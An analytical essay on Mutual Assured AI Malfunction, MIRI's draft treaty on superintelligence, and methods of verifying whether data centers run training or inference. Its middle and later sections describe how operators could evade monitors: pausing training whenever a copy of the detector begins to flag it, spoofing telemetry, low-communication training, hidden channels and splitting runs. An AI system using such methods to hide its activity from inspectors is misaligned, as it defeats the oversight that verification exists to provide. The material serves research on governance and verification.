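Mutual Assured AI Malfunction concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger them all. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case. Because large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation restrained the superpowers in the Cold War.

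Rivals would sabotage "destabilizing" projects, but the paper never defines that word in technical terms. A state should expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. The attacker therefore decides what counts as a target, as it does under the ordinary law of targeting, but without having to show that the target contributes to military action.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to coordinate so that they are less likely to attack data centers that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", and they write that greater transparency "spares the broader ecosystem of everyday AI services". They are predicting what transparency would achieve, but no state promises to leave those data centers alone, and a state that refuses inspection gets no assurance.

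The clearest example of a forbidden project is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's use of AI to assist human researchers. Hendrycks has described a recursion as thousands of AIs doing automated research. This definition does not follow the distinction between training and inference. Much of a recursion would be inference, because the AIs doing the research would be trained models producing output, although it would also involve training their successors. A data center built to serve customers could therefore host part of a recursion. A very large training run for an ordinary chatbot might not count as one if people directed it.

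A rival would first spy on a project to learn what it is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would then give states enough leverage to demand inspections. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could examine a project's code on site and report only whether it is building a destabilizing model.

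### Staying vulnerable on purpose

The MAIM paper recommends other measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. States should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary", but they still want large data centers built far from cities so that an attack would not endanger city residents.

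Building a data center in a remote area would protect people but could make the data center easier to attack lawfully. If it qualified as a military objective, an attacker would have fewer civilian casualties to weigh against the military advantage.

States would also agree not to fortify their data centers. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. A MAIM regime would keep AI projects open to attack, unlike the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites.

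Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War strategists did. But they also recommend that states improve their ability to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reads the paper as both predicting and recommending MAIM, which seems right.

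The legal justification for sabotage is weak. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage of a superintelligence project self-defense and argue that states could treat a bid for dominance as an act of war. But training a model is not an armed attack, which Article 51 of the UN Charter requires for self-defense, and Israel's similar argument about a future danger from the Osirak reactor did not persuade the Security Council.

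Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. Wildeford and Delaney were less sure in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), observing that governments saw training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centers as "beyond the pale". The strikes of 2026 have weakened the claim about missiles. But the attackers were already at war with the countries they struck, or with those countries' allies, so the strikes are poor evidence that governments would accept a peacetime attack to stop a training run.

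### A moratorium enforced by airstrike

Before MAIM, the best-known plan of this kind came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts that Yudkowsky, in a 2023 TIME article, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

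Under Yudkowsky's plan, states would agree on the line before anyone enforced it, which gives a data center's owner more warning than MAIM does. However, the country facing the airstrike would never have accepted the agreement. A treaty does not bind countries outside it, and a violation by one of them would not give the treaty's members a right to bomb it under the UN Charter.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a much more detailed version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would last, potentially for decades, until the members judged that superintelligence could be developed safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

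### Thresholds in the draft agreement

The draft limits the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP. It would also require any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The two kinds of limit work together. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16. The last column below shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, running at half its peak speed, would take to reach each limit.

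| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 15 days |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods | 4 years for the upper limit |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 4 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 5 months |

A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the monitoring rule in about two weeks, but would need years to break the main ban. A patient group could break the limit on further training in about five months.

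The limits are far below the current frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would ban new training at either scale. They chose low limits because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

Existing models could stay in use, and the draft explicitly exempts safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars. But it would also restrict research into better training methods, because they undermine a limit measured in FLOP. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

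The draft comes closer than MAIM to protecting inference while restricting frontier training, but its exemption for inference is conditional. Scher and colleagues write that if a developer had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well. They exempt inference because they want training to stop before such a model exists.

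Commercial inference would also stay under inspection, because almost any data center serving the public has more than 16 advanced chips. Inspection matters because of the short breakout time, meaning the time between permitted use and a violation. If a commercial operator linked 100,000 H100s for a single training run at half their peak speed, the run would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. That would produce a model on the scale of some existing ones, not a superintelligence, and a more dangerous run would take longer. But the breakout time would still be far shorter than the eight days that the hypothetical enrichment plant needed to turn 60 percent uranium into weapons material.

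Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness. If governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to keep the benefits of current AI. They rely instead on verification and a strong will to enforce the limits.

### What violators would face

Enforcement begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If a state or group continued working toward superintelligence, members could escalate to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This wording is vaguer than Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal, but it could include one. In a note, Scher and colleagues compare the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and write that governments must treat it accordingly.

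The draft also avoids the argument about intentions that arose over Osirak and Iran. Any unauthorized AI development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a government could not defend a large training run by saying it only wanted a better translation tool. This nearly reverses the presumption of civilian use in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I.

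Parties to a treaty can agree among themselves to treat such a presumption as grounds for sanctions, but they can't use it to settle whether a data center is a military objective. That still depends on whether the data center makes an effective contribution to military action. A company that exceeded 10^24 FLOP to build a shopping assistant would have broken the treaty without contributing to military action.

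### Where the red line is

Critics of MAIM mostly question whether the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a developer could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a war. MIRI adds that capabilities tend to advance together. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so a rival can't easily separate harmless progress from dangerous progress. Developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after the main training run.

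Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line and that precise lines are not essential. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but other states still seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the possibility still restrains Russia.

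Ambiguity about where the line is works well for deterrence, because a government that is unsure may stay well away from it. It is much less useful for protection. The owner of a commercial data center wants to know what it must do to avoid an attack, and "don't be destabilizing" is little help if the rival decides what that means.

MIRI fears that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is long enough. They suggest that if that proves too short, inspections could support earlier red lines.

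MIRI would prefer to draw the line at chip manufacturing or at the concentration of computing power in data centers, both of which are easier to observe than a model's abilities. But a large concentration of chips looks much the same whether it trains models or answers customers' questions, so a line drawn there would also catch commercial inference. The draft agreement, which the critique's author David Abecassis helped write, deals with this by letting large data centers operate under inspection.

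### Seeing the project, and surviving the response

A state cannot threaten a rival's AI project unless it can see the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises this objection to MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might hide or disperse their data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would at least push states toward inspections.

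MIRI considers that argument circular. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but it can't make a convincing threat if it needs the inspections to identify those projects. It might instead threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI. It would then be using the facilities that MAIM is meant to spare as leverage for inspections.

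Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program, but inspectors lost access to the Iranian sites that were bombed. If the same happened at data centers, the attacker would know less about the project after the first attack, just when it had to decide whether to attack again.

The most serious danger is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue. Defenders of MAIM reply that an attacker would start with small actions and leave time to negotiate. This would work only if small actions were effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on threatening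 missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would slow AI as its proponents predict, assuming the United States is in the lead and China is the rival. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months, and about a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives roughly 25 percent, so someone can find each step more likely than not and still doubt that MAIM would work as predicted. These probabilities are personal judgments, and the steps are not fully independent, because China would be less willing to act if it expected the United States to fight back.

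### How much delay an attack could buy

MAIM depends partly on sabotage delaying a rival substantially. MIRI doubts that it would, since a developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them down, but never stopped them. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample.

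A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much the most violent option, physically destroying computing capacity, would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence. The model starts from a forecast of each country's computing power. It then adds expected improvements in algorithms, so a method that halves the FLOP needed for a given result counts as doubling a country's effective computing power. Finally, it simulates an attack that destroys some of this capacity and compares the new date for superintelligence with the original one.

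Destroying even 90 percent of existing computing capacity has little effect, because each year brings more new computing power than the last and the defender soon replaces what it lost. Attacks that also reduce the supply of new chips cause much longer delays, especially early on, and continued attacks on replacement capacity cause the longest. But if the attack comes in the final year before superintelligence would have arrived, no scenario delays it by more than three years. The model's author suggests thinking of physical attacks as delaying superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

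An early attack would gain more time, but the attacker would have less evidence that the project was dangerous. Israel faced the same problem at Osirak.

Even these limited delays would require attacks on several dozen sites, possibly in a nuclear-armed country. The author considers such an attack enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China. It would look like the start of a major war, and it would give the survivors strong reason to hide their next project and put it under military control.

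The estimates depend on uncertain forecasts. Data on Chinese computing capacity are sparse, and the model assumes that improvements in algorithms help equally at every scale of computing. It also assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, but investors might be reluctant to pay for data centers that an enemy keeps destroying, which would lengthen the delay. The model covers only the destruction of computing capacity, so it doesn't show whether cyberattacks, sanctions or the fear of war would work better.

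### Whether an attacker could spare inference

The model simulates attacks that remove a share of a country's computing power, with no attempt to spare commercial services. An attacker that tried to spare them would probably achieve less, because a government can reassign the surviving inference capacity to AI research.

In the model's version of this response, the defender takes 90 percent of the country's remaining computing power after an attack, gives it to the leading AI company and stops using it to serve customers. In one of the heavier scenarios, this nearly offsets the damage. In some of the lighter ones, the leading company ends up with more computing power for research than it would have had without the attack.

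Inference capacity could replace much of the research capacity lost in an attack. The model assumes that serving customers takes up 37 percent of the leading company's most advanced computing power. If the company has 100 units and an attacker destroys only the 63 used for research and training, the company can cut off its customers and move the other 37 to research, provided the chips are suitable. This restores 59 percent of its former research capacity. If the government also takes over other companies' data centers, the leading company could recover much more.

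An attacker might still be able to spare inference if it aimed to ruin one training run or send a warning. But a government that wanted a delay of years would have good reason to attack commercial data centers too, or the factories that supply chips to everyone. The reason to attack inference would be even clearer if the aim were to stop a recursion, because the AIs doing the research would be running as inference.

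### Non-attack against deterrence by sabotage

A norm that protected every data center would remove the threat that MAIM relies on. If states obeyed it, a government could pursue superintelligence without fear of attack. Proponents of MAIM would see such a norm as protecting the most dangerous project in the world, much as critics in the 1980s feared that a broad ban on attacking nuclear facilities would legitimize weapons programs.

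A norm that did not cover frontier training would leave the threat in place, but it would also seem to permit attacks on training clusters. The UN Charter and the ordinary law of targeting would still apply, but an attacker could argue that states had considered protecting the clusters and chosen not to. Pakistan and most developing countries raised the same objection to narrow nuclear bans.

A non-attack norm could coexist with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction if it prohibited only physical attacks. States could still threaten covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer anyway. But if developers learned to resist those methods, the threat would weaken, and governments that still wanted to stop a project would have to break the norm or give up. An agreement not to improve security might prevent this, but it would also leave commercial services on the same networks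 easier to hack.

The MIRI draft suggests another compromise, in which inspected data centers are safe from attack as long as they stay within agreed limits. It includes a dispute resolution process to avoid unnecessary enforcement. But the Executive Council governing the agreement would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its proactive decisions. If one of them broke the limits, it could block a collective response, and the other would have to decide alone whether its rival's data centers had lost their protection.

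## Whether an inspector could tell training from inference

A rule that protected inference data centers but not frontier training clusters would need inspectors who could tell one from the other. That is difficult because the same accelerators can do both training and inference. In experiments from 2026, researchers usually detected ordinary training, and most attempts to disguise training made it slower or less efficient. But none of these experiments used more than eight accelerators at a time, and the only study of a whole data center relied on simulated power readings.

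### Signs of training

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the model processes an input and produces an output. Inference stops there, but training continues with a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change (the gradients), and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters.

In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data at the same time, each on its own group of accelerators. The copies have to combine their gradients regularly, or they would become different models. Copies that only answer users' questions do not need to communicate with each other.

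| Sign | Training | Inference | Who can see it | Possible disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between groups of chips | Heavy and regular | Light | Operator, or an inspector with access to the network | Combine gradients less often |
| Memory use | Model, gradients and optimizer data | Model and the requests in progress | The chip's own counters | Train only a small part of the model, or reserve memory in advance |
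| Power draw | Repeats with each training step | Less regular | Operator, or an inspector with a meter | Vary the steps, or mix in inference |
| Outside traffic | Little once the data has arrived | Constant requests and answers | Operator, or an inspector at the outside connection | Generate fake requests |
| Size | Very large for a frontier run | Any size | Satellite | Split the run among several sites |
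| Location | Anywhere with enough power | Often near users | Satellite | Train at a site that also serves users |

Satellites are the only source in the table that needs no cooperation from the owner, but they reveal the least about the work done inside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite and infrared images, along with suppliers' records, mainly for finding hidden data centers. Such images would not have revealed that Sasovo had supercomputers among its ordinary servers. The paper also suggests checking a facility's design, as the IAEA does, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

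### Reading the chips' own counters

AI chips already have built-in counters that measure their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models. A classifier based on these records identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training work.

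A 3 percent error rate would be a serious problem in a large data center. If 100,000 accelerators were doing only inference and a monitor judged each one separately, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. Inspectors would have to look at groups of chips over longer periods, or set a higher threshold and miss more training. The threshold would be very contentious if a data center could lose its protection from attack because of an alarm.

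Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their classifier with 20 families of disguises. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's internals and, for example, run a copy of it and pause training whenever the copy began to detect it. Such methods initially evaded detection up to 94 percent of the time. After learning from other disguises, the classifier caught 43 to 87 percent of the unfamiliar ones from that round. When the disguised training used several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6 percent. The multi-GPU result is encouraging because a frontier run needs many thousands of GPUs.

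Who controls the counters matters more than the classifier's accuracy. A cloud provider can use them to monitor customers who rent its machines, because the customers do not control the underlying system. A government inspecting the provider has a harder task, because the provider could falsify the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say their results would hold in that case only if secure hardware protected the counters, the connection to the inspector and the monitoring software.

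### Measuring power from outside

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by attaching a sensor to a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip's power briefly drops because the update's speed depends mostly on moving data through memory.

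They then made 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an extra rule that checked for the brief drop in power. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

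These classifiers have to learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the same rate on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

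The method's main weakness is the initial recording. If it leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and the inspector knows something is wrong. But an operator can also secretly train while the inspector records what is supposed to be inference. In one test, about 90 seconds of training in the recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to make the monitor completely miss training disguised in one particular way. The monitor still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training run would not have noticed the problem.

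A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the resulting rise and fall in power, which repeats about once a second. With only two meter readings a second, their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

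The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small real training runs, this kind of disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to get the same result.

However, the method detects a regular rhythm, and some inference has one too. An operator that processes a large batch of documents overnight may repeat the same steps on all its chips. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and they built their own model of how much power inference uses. Tests at a large commercial data center would show whether the method mistakes ordinary work for training.

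### Limiting the network

Inspectors could limit the connections that training needs instead of trying to detect training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) reports a test of this approach with four older GPUs in two machines. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below the proposed limit of one megabyte a second.

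They estimate a similar gap for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much in every ten-second training step, its traffic is about 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs serving the model to users needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second, even at a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second from each GPU.

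An operator could try to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin set it to combine results every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, well above the limit.

The prototype is only software on the owner's machines, so it would not stop a dishonest owner. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". A real system would need network equipment that the owner could not alter or bypass. It would also need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit.

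Some of these researchers have ties to the draft agreement that would rely on their methods. Rahman works at MIRI, which published the draft, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote it, supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's project. Both teams have published their code, so skeptics can repeat the tests.

### Recording traffic and re-running samples

A network tap copies the traffic passing through a cable. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that inspectors could add taps to existing data centers, inside the building or on its links to the outside. They could then check the recorded traffic against what the owner had declared.

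MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines taps with spot checks. The operator commits to a record of its work before it knows which parts inspectors will select. Inspectors then re-run a random sample on other machines and compare the results. If 1 percent of the records were false and inspectors re-ran 500, they would have a 99.3 percent chance of selecting at least one false record, though they would also have to recognize it as false.

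Even an honest operator's results are hard to reproduce exactly. Language models choose words partly at random, and the same calculation can give slightly different answers when chips perform its steps in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this variation by having the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers. More than 98 percent of the tokens then match. With 300 tokens, the method can almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from one with its parameters rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money.

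Checking an answer is also faster than producing it, often at three to five times the speed, because the inspector already has the full text and can process it all at once. A mathematical proof that the operator did the work correctly would require less trust, but one method that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about 44 minutes to prove that a single token from a fairly small model was computed correctly.

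DiFR's experiments tested whether an operator used the wrong model or settings, not whether it was hiding training. Re-running a sample can confirm that a declared answer came from the declared model, but it cannot show what the chips did the rest of the time, which inspectors would also need to account for.

If the operator declares a training run instead, inspectors might want to re-run parts of it. *OVIG* (2026) explains that runs are difficult to repeat exactly on systems designed for speed, and proposes comparing gradients while allowing for the small differences that hardware produces even when the declaration is true.

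The complete tap-based system is still a proposal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two groups have built prototype taps, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a gateway to capture all of a cluster's traffic. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden channels, such as radio signals or subtle changes in timing. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors could tolerate very slow channels. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years.

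### Chips that report on themselves

Future chips could produce reports that their owner cannot forge. Some of the necessary technology already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes platform attestation, which lets outsiders verify some facts about CPUs, GPUs and network chips. Proving that a chip has not trained a forbidden model is a much larger task.

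*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes secure hardware that would examine the workload locally and report only whether it complied. This would protect business secrets, although after a false alarm a developer might have to reveal its work to clear itself. The paper also proposes keeping old logs and rechecking them with better classifiers, so that cheating missed at first could still be discovered later.

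Chips could instead count their operations and stop at a limit. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), such caps depend on secure hardware still in development, and an operator might evade them by splitting a task among many chips. Neither local scanning nor operation caps have experimental results like those for power meters and traffic limits.

### How quickly an inference data center could train

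Even perfect monitoring would be of little use if an owner could finish a forbidden run before anyone responded. The breakout time for a site that already has enough chips and fast connections is:

Days = FLOP limit ÷ (accelerators × FLOP per second × utilization × 86,400)

A site with 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day if the chips achieve 40 percent of that peak in practice (40 percent utilization). It would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. From 2023 until its repeal in January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above that level.

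| Assumption | FLOP per day | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators, 40 percent utilization | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 days |
| Utilization of 20 percent | 1.7 × 10^24 | 58 days |
| 10,000 accelerators | 3.5 × 10^23 | 9.5 months |
| 1 million accelerators | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 days |
| A number format that doubles the speed | 6.9 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| Older Nvidia A100 chips | 1.1 × 10^24 | 93 days |
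| Network limits that slow training 100 times | 3.5 × 10^22 | 8 years |

The legal limit matters as much as the hardware. A training run on the same 100,000 accelerators would take hours to break the 10^24 FLOP ban in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, but more than nine months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Monthly visits might therefore be enough to enforce a high limit, but a low one would require continuous monitoring.

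The calculation assumes that the owner can switch every chip to training immediately. In practice, the owner would have to cut off its customers, who would notice. An owner that diverted only a tenth of its chips might avoid complaints, but it would then need 9.5 months to reach 10^26 operations.

### When conversion would not work

The owner of an inference network could not convert it to large-scale training if only slow connections linked its groups of chips and inspectors would notice if faster ones were added. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends ruling out as much hardware as possible because it can't support a large training run, so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

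Under a limit of one megabyte a second, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about 15 days, compared with ten seconds for a whole step in normal training. If the copies of the model exchanged gradients only every 500 steps, they would compute for about 83 minutes and then wait 15 days, making the run about 270 times slower than normal. Compressing the data to a quarter of its size would still leave the run about 67 times slower. Further advances in low-communication training could make training under the limit practical, so inspectors would have to review the limit regularly.

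The network limit does not stop each group from training a small model on its own. Seventy-two accelerators at the speed and utilization assumed above would need 110 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but they could reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit for further training of an existing model, in about 40 days. Slow connections are therefore a good way to enforce a ban on frontier training, though they do little to stop someone from adapting an existing model.

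Another option is a building designed only for inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes one with fixed software, restricted physical access and one-way data links. These features are meant to protect models from theft, but they would also make the building hard to convert to training. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions limit their general use. The data centers easiest to verify as inference sites might therefore be the most likely to have military customers, which would make them lawful targets.

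### Where the categories merge

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that consists largely of inference. A developer has a model attempt a task, such as fixing a program, many times and scores the results. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment requires a backward pass. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their network limits may not work against reinforcement learning.

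A developer could divide this work between two buildings. An inference data center could produce the attempts and send them as text to a smaller training cluster, which would return the updated model. Returning a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days at one byte per parameter and one megabyte a second. If the developer trained only a LoRA add-on, the file would be far smaller. Inspectors could counter this by recording every model the site loads, and MIRI's proposed system would allow only models on an approved list.

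Synthetic data, meaning text or images that one model produces to train another, is even harder to detect. The model does the same work as when it answers customers, and only the use of the output differs. Inspectors could find out how much data left the building and where it went, but the recipient might use it for training months later in another country.

Developers can also spread one training run over several data centers. A site with 10,000 accelerators would take 9.5 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but ten such sites together would take only 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay. A reader's comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests that inspectors could compare fingerprints of the data leaving one site and the data arriving at another. That would work for declared connections between inspected sites, but a single uninspected site would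 leave a gap.

AI models that do research pose a different problem, because they can advance the frontier without training anything themselves. Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 such agents in September 2026. Power-meter readings would look much the same whether an agent was designing a better training method or writing code for a bank. Tests that detect only training would therefore miss much of the "intelligence recursion" that supporters of MAIM want to deter.

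One proposed answer is to monitor what the models are doing. Plan A is a proposal for a verified US–China agreement on AI, and a comment in the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that such monitoring would catch people who secretly used legal models for AI research. But a person or another AI system would have to examine users' requests, which would reduce users' privacy. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring power or network traffic, but they couldn't tell from those measurements what the research is about.

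Estimates of how developers divide their computing are rough, including the 2026 attack model's figure of 37 percent for serving customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite 2025 work which found that experiments, as opposed to final training runs, use a significant share of computing. Experiments can combine training and inference in many ways, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests did not cover such experiments.

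### Uranium and computation

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples to measure its enrichment. If a plant has enriched uranium to 60 percent, that material remains unless someone has diluted it or used it up. Tiny particles on the equipment may also reveal what the plant did before inspectors arrived.

Computation leaves no comparable residue. An accelerator that has just trained a frontier model looks the same as one that has run inference for a month. The trained model is a file that its owner can copy elsewhere before deleting the original. Inspectors therefore depend on records made during the work, either in the operator's logs or by the inspectors' own instruments.

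Electricity is the closest thing inspectors have to a physical quantity they could account for, because every operation uses some. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden computation a power record can rule out. But the operator controls how much energy each operation needs, through the number format, the data and the chip's speed, so it can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for undeclared work.

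They measured these variations on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the power record alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They found a practical schedule that hid at least 41 percent. With the most cooperation they considered, including permission to re-run the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

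If those percentages applied to the 100,000 accelerators in the breakout calculation, the accelerators could perform 10^26 hidden operations in about 28 days at 41 percent of peak capacity, or in about 196 days at 5.9 percent. These comparisons are rough, because hidden operations may be less useful for training than ordinary ones. A power meter can help an inspector recognize a training run, but by itself it is a poor measure of how much computation took place.

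Inspectors could also try to account for how the chips' time was used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that verifying nearly all of a data center's significant work would also show that no significant forbidden work took place there. This resembles nuclear accounting, with hours of computing instead of kilograms of uranium. But computing time that is unaccounted for is harder to investigate than missing uranium, which inspectors might still find.

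An interruption in monitoring would therefore harm verification more at a training cluster than at an enrichment plant. If Iran let the IAEA back into its bombed sites, inspectors could at least measure whatever uranium they found. After a month without access to the 100,000-accelerator site, inspectors could not rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, even by measuring the chips.

### Counting the chips

Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can count chips, even if they can't physically measure a computation. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, says that computing resources are measurable and that a small number of companies have most of the necessary computing power. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing Plan A, say that about 99 percent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. They estimate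 that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

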